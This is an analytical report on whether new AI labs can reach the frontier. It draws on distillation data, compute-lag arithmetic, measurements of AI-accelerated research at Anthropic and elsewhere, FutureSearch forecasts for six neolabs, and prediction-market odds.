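The best-documented case of a latecomer catching up comes from biology. At the CASP contest in late 2020, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein shapes far better than any earlier system, but described it only in outline. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, without knowing AlphaFold 2's exact design or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published those details in July 2021, the same day the academics published their system.

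The academics who built RoseTTAFold quickly reproduced most of AlphaFold 2's advance with about half as much compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, but their system was still clearly worse. It scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

Copying was faster with reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached the same level 4.3 months later, according to *How far behind are open models?*. Epoch AI also mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumour is true, a company with plenty of compute and experienced staff can copy much faster than DeepSeek did.

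Even a company that learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release would have to train its own version. If training took three months, the ECI record would rise by 3.5 points in the meantime at the recent pace. Copying does not remove the need for experiments either, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research compute on them.

The leaders can copy too, and DeepSeek makes this easy by publishing its methods and model weights. Researchers also move between leaders and latecomers in both directions. A latecomer has more to learn, so copying probably helps it somewhat more, but not nearly enough to offset a tenfold difference in compute. As a rough guide to how much firms gain from their rivals' research, Epoch AI cites an economic study of firms working on similar technology. When a firm's rivals increased their research spending by 10%, the firm's market value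 rose by 2% to 3%.

### Distillation

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps a latecomer more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Those outputs often include the stronger model's reasoning as well as its final answers.

DeepSeek tested distillation by using R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. In the table below, AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. Size is the number of parameters a model uses for each word or part of a word.

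| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% of its score on GPQA, so MATH scores alone overstate how much compute distillation can replace. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the compute needed for a given MATH score a hundredfold or more, but the compute needed for a given GPQA score only severalfold. All four smaller models scored below R1 on all three tests.

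Evidence on broader ability is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. The mini model scores 4.4 points lower on the ECI, which puts it about four months behind. From examples like these, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a compute gap severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

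The data for distillation are cheap to collect. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude, may have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each.

A company cannot learn everything by distilling other companies' models. Reasoning models get much of their ability from trial and error on huge numbers of tasks, and a latecomer still has to build those tasks and pay for that training. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks they were trained for but worse elsewhere. And a leader could keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers.

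A new American lab has a further problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. The lab could instead train its model on the outputs of an open-weight model whose licence allows this, such as one of DeepSeek's, but that model would already be months behind the leaders.

### From a compute gap to a lag in months

Suppose a latecomer has a tenth of the leader's compute, and distillation makes up for a factor of three. The remaining gap is 10/3, or about 3.3-fold. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, the time since the leader had only as much as the latecomer effectively has now is

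lag in months = 12 × ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth)

If the leader's compute is 3.3 times the latecomer's and grows fourfold a year, the latecomer is about ten months behind. The lag stays at ten months only if the latecomer's compute also grows fourfold a year. If the latecomer's compute grows threefold, then after a year the gap is 4.4-fold and the lag is 13 months.

This calculation leaves out improvements in methods. Suppose better methods make the same compute three times as productive each year, and the latecomer can copy them immediately. The leader's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, so the leader passed the latecomer's current level more recently than calculated.

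| Compute gap | What distillation makes up for | Remaining gap | Lag, compute alone | Lag, with better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | nothing | 10-fold | 20 months | 11 months |
| 10-fold | a factor of 3 | 3.3-fold | 10 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | a factor of 5 | 2-fold | 6 months | 3 months |
| 17-fold (Reflection and OpenAI) | a factor of 3 | 5.7-fold | 15 months | 8 months |

The threefold improvement in methods is only an assumption, but it brings the result close to the lags Epoch AI has measured. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The average between January 2023 and October 2025 was three months. Most companies that release strong open-weight models have far less compute than the leaders, so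 this lag is a fair guide to what a latecomer can achieve.

The four-month lag depends on a generous test. For each day, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test this, they refitted the ECI many times on random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. A model could therefore count as level even if it was probably worse. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

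The average gap of eight points (90% interval 7 to 11) also suggests a longer lag, almost seven months at 14 points a year. Two newer comparisons by Epoch AI, listed in *Open-weight models*, give similar lags for narrower skills, with six to seven months for hacking and about seven for working out how to assemble furniture from photos. All these figures probably understate the lag, because the closed companies have stronger models they have not released.

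A lag in months can also look small just after the leader has made a big jump. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 was already at 60 when GLM-5.2 reached 51.

If a company with a tenth of the leader's compute is only seven months behind, it must have made up for part of the gap by being more efficient. Counting only the growth in compute, which is fourfold a year, seven months corresponds to a 2.2-fold gap, so efficiency made up for the remaining factor of about 4.5. Counting improvements in methods as well, efficiency made up for a factor of about 2.3. Both factors are consistent with the several-fold gain that Epoch AI expects from distillation.

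Individual models show the same pattern. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, less than two points below GPT-5, which had come out almost six months earlier. In Epoch AI's table, K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train in a single run, roughly a tenth of the 6.6 × 10^25 or so for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative.

### Why catching up is easier than overtaking

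A company that copied the leader's methods perfectly but had less compute would still build worse models. To get ahead, it would need something the leader lacks. Chinese companies have been in this position for years, and they have kept pace with the leader without overtaking it. Since 2023, their best models have trailed the American frontier on the ECI by an average of seven months and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI.

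*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a follower can overtake, using a model of two firms competing for one patent. In the simplest version, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends only on how long it has worked on the problem, so the firm that started earlier always has the better chance, provided it keeps going. If the patent is not valuable enough for both firms to race to the end, the later firm gives up immediately, even if it started only a day after its rival.

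The follower has no reason to start spending, even though it could get lucky and make the discovery, because the leader won't give way. At some point the leader will have enough experience to expect a profit even if the follower stays in, while the follower would still expect a loss and have to quit. Both firms know this, so the leader has no reason to give way before then.

The follower has a chance only if it can become the favourite, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. This can happen if the research has stages, because a follower that gets lucky and makes a preliminary invention first can start the next stage while the former leader is still working on the previous one. It can also happen if firms learn about each other's progress late, because the follower can work at double speed before the leader notices.

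An invented example shows how slim the second kind of chance can be. Suppose the patent is worth $100 million. In each period, a firm can take one step forward for $5 million or two steps for $12 million, without seeing what its rival is doing. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and if they have gone equally far, each has a 50% chance.

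The follower can tie by taking two steps if the leader takes only one, but if the leader also takes two, the follower wastes its $12 million. So neither firm should be predictable. In equilibrium, the leader takes two steps 76% of the time, and the follower gives up 86% of the time and takes two steps otherwise. The follower ties in only about 3% of races. A follower that is two steps behind the leader always gives up.

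AI companies differ from these firms in important ways. They do not compete for a single prize, and the race does not end when someone takes first place. A company in fifth place can still sell its AI models, which is why Mistral could fall 17 months behind and stay in business. A start-up also cannot choose to work at double speed if its rival has ten times as many chips. The model is more useful for showing that a follower does not have a good chance of overtaking just because the gap is small.

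Reasoning models were a new stage of this kind, beginning in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek came within two and a half months of the leader with R1, but by the spring of 2026 it was 13 months behind. A plausible explanation is that everyone started near the beginning, and the leaders' larger supply of compute mattered more as the technique matured.

Secrecy may help some newcomers in the way the model describes. Safe Superintelligence has published nothing about its methods, so its rivals can't easily respond to them. But the incumbents also hide their best work, so a newcomer can't tell how far ahead they are.

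### Kimi K3 as a test

Moonshot released Kimi K3 three months after Epoch AI's essay came out, so the model is a good test of the essay's predictions. Epoch AI expected companies with little compute to get close to the frontier without leading it, and to save much more compute if they concentrated on narrow skills. K3 roughly matched these expectations, taking first place in front-end coding but not leading any of the overall rankings.

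K3 came closer than usual, though. In May, Moonshot's best model was 7.8 points behind the leader on the ECI, close to the average gap for open-weight models. In August, K3 was 5.2 points behind. The change is well within the scores' error margins, but it goes against the idea that the leaders' advantage was steadily growing. In April, the US government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the American leaders, according to Axios.

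OpenAI widened the gap again in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166, almost nine points above K3's August score, a lead of about seven and a half months. Moonshot seems to have come close to the leaders for a few weeks and then fallen back to the usual distance.

Moonshot's total compute is unknown, so K3 doesn't show whether efficiency is replacing compute. The company may have had more chips than outsiders assume. Axios reports that smuggling networks have supplied Chinese companies with restricted Nvidia chips. K3 would be the best example yet of a latecomer catching up with little compute if Moonshot had few chips, but it would be evidence that latecomers need a lot of compute if Moonshot had many.

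### If AI speeds up AI research

The leaders could extend their lead if their models help them build better ones. In April, Epoch AI called the gains from this help perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected them to grow within a few years. Seven months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence that they had grown.

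A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. On the team's main measure, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and thought AI might be responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

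The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or other companies may tune their models more heavily to benchmarks. METR also relied on tests with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

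Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could copy some of what it has learned.

If the acceleration is real and is limited to the leading companies, a newcomer's position gets much worse. For example, a newcomer might be seven points behind and improving at 14 points a year, the same pace as the leader. If the leader's pace doubles to 28 points a year and the newcomer's does not change, the newcomer will be 21 points behind after a year.

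Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. A model's capability depends on both the compute used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast as before for total progress to double. For example, if growth in compute used to account for 40% of progress and better methods for 60%, the contribution from methods would have to rise from 60% to 160% of the old total, or 2.7-fold.

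Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of new methods ∝ √(researchers' work × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays the same, researchers must get about seven times as much done (2.7 squared) for methods to improve 2.7 times as fast. Cotra puts this figure at four to nine at the start of the acceleration and about ten now, because the easiest improvements are already gone. Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as 12 in informal polls, but METR gave the polls little weight because staff had answered them without much thought.

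By the same formula, a newcomer with a tenth of the leader's compute for experiments and an equally large and productive staff would find new methods at roughly √0.1, or 32%, of the leader's pace. To match the leader, its staff would have to be ten times as productive. Jeff Dean claims a tenfold productivity gain for Discovery Loop's staff, which would be just enough if the company had as many people as the leader. But it has only 43, and the gain would not close the gap if Anthropic's researchers had sped up just as much.

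Cotra also expects the effect to compound, since better models would speed up work on their successors. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This feedback loop would favour whichever company started it first, and no newcomer is known to have models as strong as Anthropic's.

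OpenAI's figures point the same way, though they measure tasks rather than overall progress. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

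Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, found that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. Since research is a chain of different tasks, the ones agents do badly could limit how much the whole process speeds up.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant acceleration in its own work in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and investment. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in Google's recent gains,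 according to The News International. Either Google changed its position within weeks or it missed something in its October measurements.

A newcomer can buy some of the same help, because the incumbents sell access to their agents. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October. At that rate, Discovery Loop's 43 people would cost about $26 million over 250 working days, around 2% of the company's first funding round. If all 43 matched OpenAI's heaviest users, who used $23,000 worth a day, the cost would be about $250 million a year, a fifth of the round. The incumbents' main advantage is access rather than money, because they can use their strongest models months before anyone else, or without ever selling them.

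### If a different method wins

All these calculations assume that the winning company will use roughly today's methods. If a different approach turned out to be much better, the incumbents' experience would help them less, and a newcomer might start almost even with them. The founders of three of the best-known neolabs are betting that this will happen.

Sutskever argues that AI is moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. For several years, companies could reliably improve their models by using the same methods with more data and compute. But the supply of good human text is limited, and people learn new skills from far fewer examples than models need. Sutskever thinks current methods lack something fundamental, and that finding it will depend more on ideas than on having the largest possible cluster.

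Silver argues that a system that learns from people's writing mostly learns what people already know, while one that learns from its own experience could go further. The best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, which he worked on at DeepMind. It learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which most work lacks. The incumbents also already use a lot of reinforcement learning, so Ineffable would have to find a much better form of it.

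LeCun thinks text is the wrong starting point. A young child learns how objects behave by watching and touching them, and little of that knowledge is written down. AMI's world models are meant to learn how objects behave and use that knowledge to plan. If human-level intelligence requires world models, the companies with the best language models have a smaller lead than their scores suggest. But those language models have kept improving quickly at writing, coding and mathematics, the skills the main leaderboards test.

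In *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze*, Likomanova argues that incumbents might miss such a change because they have invested billions in the transformer and have little incentive to abandon it. Likomanova works for Radical Ventures, which invests in neolabs. Likomanova also says that the returns from scaling are diminishing, which is hard to reconcile with the recent rise in the ECI. The point about incentives is stronger, since Google invented the transformer but OpenAI built the first leading products with it.

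The usual reply is that incumbents would adopt the new method. Once others know that an approach works, they can reproduce it in months, as happened with RoseTTAFold and R1, and an incumbent can then apply it with far more compute. Suppose a newcomer with a tenth of the leader's compute finds a method 20 times as efficient as the leader's. The newcomer would have twice the leader's effective compute until the leader copied the method, and a tenth afterwards.

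But a newcomer could take first place in the few months before incumbents copied its method. OpenAI led the ECI for 194 days after releasing its first reasoning models. It already had plenty of compute when it found the method, so a newcomer would probably lead for less time, but even two months would count under any rule that accepts a short lead. Copying by incumbents is therefore a better reason to doubt that a newcomer would stay first than to doubt that it could get there.

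Finding a method that makes up for a tenfold gap in computing power is the harder part. Epoch AI considers such methods rare and names reasoning models as a possible example. A newcomer would also need to turn the method into a general assistant before its rivals learned enough to reproduce it. Keeping the method secret gets harder each time someone leaves the company, and Safe Superintelligence has already lost a co-founder to Meta.

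A method invented at an incumbent can still help a newcomer, because its inventors can leave. Some of the researchers behind scaling laws left to found Anthropic. Sutskever and Silver also left the companies where they did their best-known work, but nobody outside their new companies has yet seen the methods they hope to find.

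## What forecasters expect

FutureSearch has published the date by which it expects each of the six best-known neolabs to have a frontier model. AI systems produce its forecasts by researching the current situation, breaking a question into parts and combining several estimates, according to *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, The Transcript Desk's interview with FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz.

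FutureSearch counts a company that releases models as having reached the top if one of them places in the top five on a recognised index. A company that keeps its models private also counts if reporting and independent experts establish that its best model is in the same class. For Discovery Loop, the index is the Intelligence Index, which ranks individual models, so one company can hold several places. FutureSearch reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot held all five top places in August.

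| Company | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Compute at end of 2028, in gigawatts (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | November 2027 | April 2031 | July 2039 | 0.29 (0.06 to 1.09) |
| Reflection AI | June 2028 | October 2031 | never | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.6) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2028 | January 2032 | June 2041 | 0.9 (0.15 to 1.8) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | August 2029 | October 2036 | never | 0.16 (0.025 to 0.75) |
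| Discovery Loop | June 2029 | January 2038 | never | 0.21 (0.01 to 1.15) |
| AMI Labs | September 2030 | June 2039 | never | 0.028 (0.003 to 0.21) |

"Never" means that FutureSearch sees at least a 10% chance that the company will not have a frontier model at any date.

FutureSearch's system first estimated a date for each company, then revised it to account for the difficulties that all such challengers face. FutureSearch says the revision moved all six dates later, by a few months for Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and by several years for Discovery Loop. If FutureSearch has overestimated those difficulties, all six dates are too late.

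The figures also differ across FutureSearch's own pages. Its page on SSI gives a median of June 2030, ten months earlier than the table. In late November, FutureSearch's median compute forecasts were lower for Thinking Machines (0.7 gigawatts) and Ineffable (0.11 gigawatts), partly because start-ups were finding it harder to finance hardware.

Even 0.9 gigawatts is less than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Discovery Loop's 0.21 gigawatts is about what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, although newer chips would do more computation with the same power. SSI has the earliest forecast date, despite having a third of Thinking Machines' expected compute, because FutureSearch gives it credit for its funding and for priority access to Nvidia's next generation of hardware.

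FutureSearch gives Discovery Loop a late date mainly because it doubts that the company wants to build its own general model. Jeff Dean, a Discovery Loop founder, advises start-ups to avoid tasks that general models already do well. FutureSearch counts xAI as reaching the frontier with Grok 4, after about 28 months, and Moonshot with Kimi K3, after about three years. From these cases it concludes that Discovery Loop would need at least three years even if it changed course immediately and raised billions. The 10% chance by June 2029 covers roughly that scenario, perhaps with Alphabet paying for a very large training run.

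### From dates to probabilities

These dates imply rough probabilities for other years. Reflection has a 10% chance by June 2028 and a 50% chance by October 2031, 40 months later. If the chance rises steadily between those dates, it goes up by one percentage point a month, reaching 16% by the end of 2028 and 40% by the end of 2030. FutureSearch also gave Reflection a 25% chance by September 2029, which matches this steady rise exactly.

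| Company | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 23% | 46% |
| Reflection AI | 16% | 40% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 15% | 38% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | under 10% | 17% |
| Discovery Loop | under 10% | 17% |
| AMI Labs | under 10% | 11% |

The chance that at least one company has a frontier model by the end of 2030 would be 88% if the six outcomes were independent, and 46%, the same as SSI's chance alone, if they were linked as closely as possible. Both figures are higher than the dates in the 2030s might suggest, but only Discovery Loop was founded after 2025.

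Reaching first place is less likely than reaching the top five. Of the 21 companies used for the base rate, five are known to have had a model in the top five, and two of those have led an overall leaderboard alone. Applying that two-in-five ratio to Discovery Loop's 17% for reaching the top five gives a 7% chance of leading by the end of 2030.

Even 7% is probably too high, because a company can't lead a public ranking with a private model. FutureSearch thinks that if Discovery Loop builds a frontier model, the most plausible outcome is that it never releases the model but outside experts vouch for it. The lack of a public release is an even bigger obstacle for SSI. FutureSearch sees a 40% chance that SSI will publish nothing through 2028, and only a 30% chance that its first public output by then will be a model or product. The remaining 30% is for a research paper or demonstration, which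 would not put SSI on a leaderboard.

### Compared with past newcomers

Five of the 21 companies reached the top five, which gives a historical rate for the same event. The 21 companies competed for a combined total of about 79 years, counting each company's years only until it reached the top five. Adding half a success to the five, as is usual, gives a rate of 5.5/79, or 7% a year. At that rate, a company competing from now until the end of 2030 would have about a 25% chance of reaching the top five, compared with an average of 28% across FutureSearch's six estimates.

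FutureSearch's forecasts are less pessimistic than they look. With a 7% chance each year, a company would take nearly ten years to reach a cumulative chance of 50%, which from today means the middle of 2036. The median forecast for Ineffable is October 2036.

The individual forecasts differ from the historical rate more than their average does. SSI's 46% is almost twice the historical rate, which is generous for a company that has released nothing. Some of the difference arises because SSI can count under the definition without releasing a model, and because several of the 21 companies had only a small fraction of SSI's money. But reaching the top five is harder than it was when Mistral reached third in early 2024, because the incumbents now have several strong models each.

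The 17% forecast for Discovery Loop is lower than the historical rate, which would give a company founded in August 2026 about a 27% chance of reaching the top five by the end of 2030. For first place, the historical rate of 3% a year gives about 12%, while FutureSearch's forecast implies 7% or less. The 21 companies were all trying to build general models, and Discovery Loop may not be. A company founded in 2026 with similar people and money that did aim for first place could therefore deserve a higher estimate than Discovery Loop. FutureSearch has not published a forecast for such a company.

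### Whether investors are betting against superintelligence

FutureSearch argues that people who put billions into neolabs must expect language models to stop improving much. If AI soon begins to improve itself, the companies with the best models and the most chips will benefit first, and a newcomer that catches up in the late 2030s will be too late to matter. FutureSearch predicts that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any of the six neolabs has "anything serious".

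FutureSearch's own dates only partly support this argument. It helped produce the timelines for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which automated AI research leads quickly to superintelligence, and it forecasts superhuman AI around 2031. Its median dates for SSI, Reflection and Thinking Machines to catch up run from April 2031 to January 2032. By these figures, each of the three has a roughly even chance of catching up by about the time superhuman AI arrives. The dates support the argument better for Ineffable, Discovery Loop and AMI, whose medians are five to eight years later.

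Some of the investors also say they believe in recursive self-improvement, which FutureSearch thinks they reject. One of Discovery Loop's lead investors described the company's mission as building "recursively self-improving superintelligence", according to FutureSearch's *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Should Automate Chip Design First*. Radical Ventures names self-improvement as one of the main approaches among neolabs and has invested in Inherent, which pursues it. Such investors are betting that self-improvement could take off outside the largest companies, rather than expecting a plateau. They could well be wrong, especially if Anthropic's models are already speeding up its research.

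Radical responds to doubters that OpenAI and Anthropic have shown a new team can reach the frontier, and that one such success could pay for many failures. Investors could also make money by selling to a larger company well before 2031.

Radical has a financial interest in this view. It co-led Discovery Loop's first funding round, lists 15 other model companies in its portfolio, and ends its essay by inviting neolab founders to get in touch. FutureSearch sells forecasts, so it also benefits, less directly, when a bold claim gets attention. FutureSearch's argument still holds for investors who expect superintelligence by 2028 and want to own a company that competes with OpenAI for years afterwards. They have little reason to buy shares in AMI.

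### Prediction markets

On Polymarket and Kalshi, traders bet on which company will have the best AI model on a given date. A contract pays $1 if it wins and nothing otherwise, so a price of 12 cents implies a chance of roughly 12%. According to DeFi Rate, "best" usually means first on Arena's text leaderboard, at a time and under settings specified in the contract. In the December contracts, Polymarket traders choose a company, so a bet on Google can win with any eligible Google model, while Kalshi traders choose a particular model.

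| Date of the odds | Question | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Best-placed other company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | First at the end of March | 79% | 4% | 6% | 10% | DeepSeek, 3% |
| First half of 2026 | First at the end of June | 21% | 70% | 7% | 1% | Meta, 1% |
| Late July 2026 | First at the end of December | 12% | not known | 9% | 3% | DeepSeek, 2% |
| 13 October 2026 | First at the end of October | 70% | 23% | under 1% | not known | Meta, 3.5% |

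The first and second rows come from copies of Polymarket's pages *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* and *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, respectively. The July odds come from Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*, and the October odds come from 吳 (2026), *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*.

No company founded after 2025 appears by name in any of these odds. Orrery's list includes placeholders called "Company B" and "Company D" at 50 cents each, but nobody had traded them, so the price isn't evidence of their chances. In the June market, which had attracted $5.9 million in bets, older outsiders such as Mistral, Z.ai and DeepSeek were each below 1%. All three already had strong models, so a company with none should have had an even smaller chance over the same few months.

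A different Polymarket question gave outsiders much higher odds. In May 2026, *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* had ByteDance at 15%, Meta at 14%, Moonshot at 9% and Mistral at 8%. Taking first place at any time before a deadline is easier than holding it on one day. But the odds for the eleven companies other than Google, OpenAI and xAI add up to 111%, which implies that about one of them would take first place within seven months. Only four companies had led Arena in the previous three years. The market was also tiny. Nobody had bought the Alibaba contract, which was priced at 9%, and traders had bet only $82 on Z.ai.

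Very low prices are unreliable even in larger markets. A trader who thinks a 1-cent contract is worthless has to tie up 99 cents, perhaps for months, to earn that one cent, so few bother and the price stays too high.

Kalshi has a market on which company will lead the coding section of LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly changed questions, on 31 December 2026. If a company that Kalshi hasn't listed comes first, all nine contracts pay nothing. In August an eight-member panel put the chance of this at 9.5%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). The obvious candidate was Abacus.AI, an existing company whose coding model was in fifth place. It had made the model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K3, so a win would have owed much to another company's work. The 9.5% is therefore a poor guide to the chance that a new company will lead an overall leaderboard.

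### The prediction about a Chinese lab

The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes each year, ends with about ten predictions that the next year's report grades. The 2025 report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-led frontier on a major leaderboard, such as Arena or the Intelligence Index. Like the question about new companies, this prediction concerns whether a group that has never led will take first place by a deadline.

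The 2026 report graded the prediction a hit because Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's web development board in July. This was a lead on one task and not overall, according to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, written before the grading, said that the result should cover broad ability and that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." By that stricter test, the prediction failed. In mid-November, the best Chinese model ranked 20th on Arena's overall text board, 39 points behind the leading model, from Google, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

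A forecast about a company founded after 2025 could run into the same dispute if that company led one specialised board. None of the nine predictions for 2027 is about a new company taking the lead. Benaich's *The State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, described the frontier as a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By mid-November, Meta had the third-ranked model on Arena, ahead of Anthropic's best.

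### Musk's forecast for Grok 5

According to IBTimes UK, Elon Musk predicted on 10 November 2026 that Grok 5 would overtake Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, or by early February 2027. IT之家 reported that Opus 5.5 was fourth on Arena in mid-November, 19 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. Grok 5 could therefore overtake it and still rank only fourth.

Musk's previous forecast, that xAI would be first by January 2026, was wrong. xAI is too old to count as a newcomer here, so success for Grok 5 would not settle the question. It would show that a company can return to the top after more than a year away, which is easier if it already has a huge data centre.

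### How accurate such forecasts have been

Nobody can yet check FutureSearch's dates for the six neolabs, since the earliest, the 10% mark for SSI, is almost a year away. Some of its shorter-term forecasts have already come due. In June it expected Google to release Gemini 3.5 Pro around 1 July, with an 80% interval that ended on 6 August. Google then reportedly scrapped and rebuilt the underlying model, and FutureSearch called its own forecast bad. In August it gave SSI a 38% chance of releasing or announcing something before 2027, but cut the figure to 3% after the rumoured August launch did not happen.

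FutureSearch also underestimated how fast Discovery Loop would grow. In August it expected the company to have 20 employees besides the founders by January 2027, and thought December 2026 was about the earliest likely date. By the start of December Discovery Loop had 43 people. Hiring quickly is much easier than training a leading model, but it is the first part of the forecast that anyone can test.

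FutureSearch says it picked Anthropic in January to become the top lab of 2026. That would have been a good call, because Polymarket traders were then giving Anthropic less than a 4% chance of leading Arena at the end of March, and it did lead. Near the end of March, the price of a $1 contract on Anthropic had reached 99.5 cents, according to Accrue.

The 2025 market swung similarly. Kubinec reports in *Prediction markets* that OpenAI was the favourite when Kalshi opened the market in November 2024, xAI led at 35% for two weeks in March, and Google passed 91% after releasing Gemini 3. The odds that a Chinese model would take first place rose above 40% after DeepSeek released R1, but had fallen to about 2% by the end of the year. Traders seem to react strongly when a company releases a good model. Kubinec also doubts their judgment because, at the end of 2025, they saw a 36% chance that someone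 would buy Anthropic within a year, despite its enormous price.

The State of AI Report has the longest public forecasting record. By its own grading, 33 of its 69 graded predictions since 2018 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Because it grades itself, the 48% hit rate may be a little generous. Many of the misses were right about the direction but too early. In 2021, for example, it predicted that Anthropic would establish itself within a year as a third centre of advanced AI research, alongside OpenAI and DeepMind. It graded this prediction a miss in 2022, but Claude 3 Opus took the lead on the ECI less than a year and a half later. The 2021 report also correctly predicted that a well-funded new company would set out to build general AI for a particular industry. It counted Adept as that company, though Adept never led a frontier leaderboard.

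Forecasters do better when they only have to extend a trend. At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted that year's best benchmark scores in a survey by AI Digest, and Epoch AI later compared the median predictions with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median prediction was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On a software engineering test, the median was 88% and the best score was 81%. The biggest error among the five benchmarks was on hacking tasks, where the median was 62% and the best model scored 82%. Predictions about companies were worse. The median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

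The timing of self-improvement, on which FutureSearch's larger argument depends, has also been hard to predict. The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had assumed for 2025. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has since almost doubled suggests that the gap narrowed in 2026.
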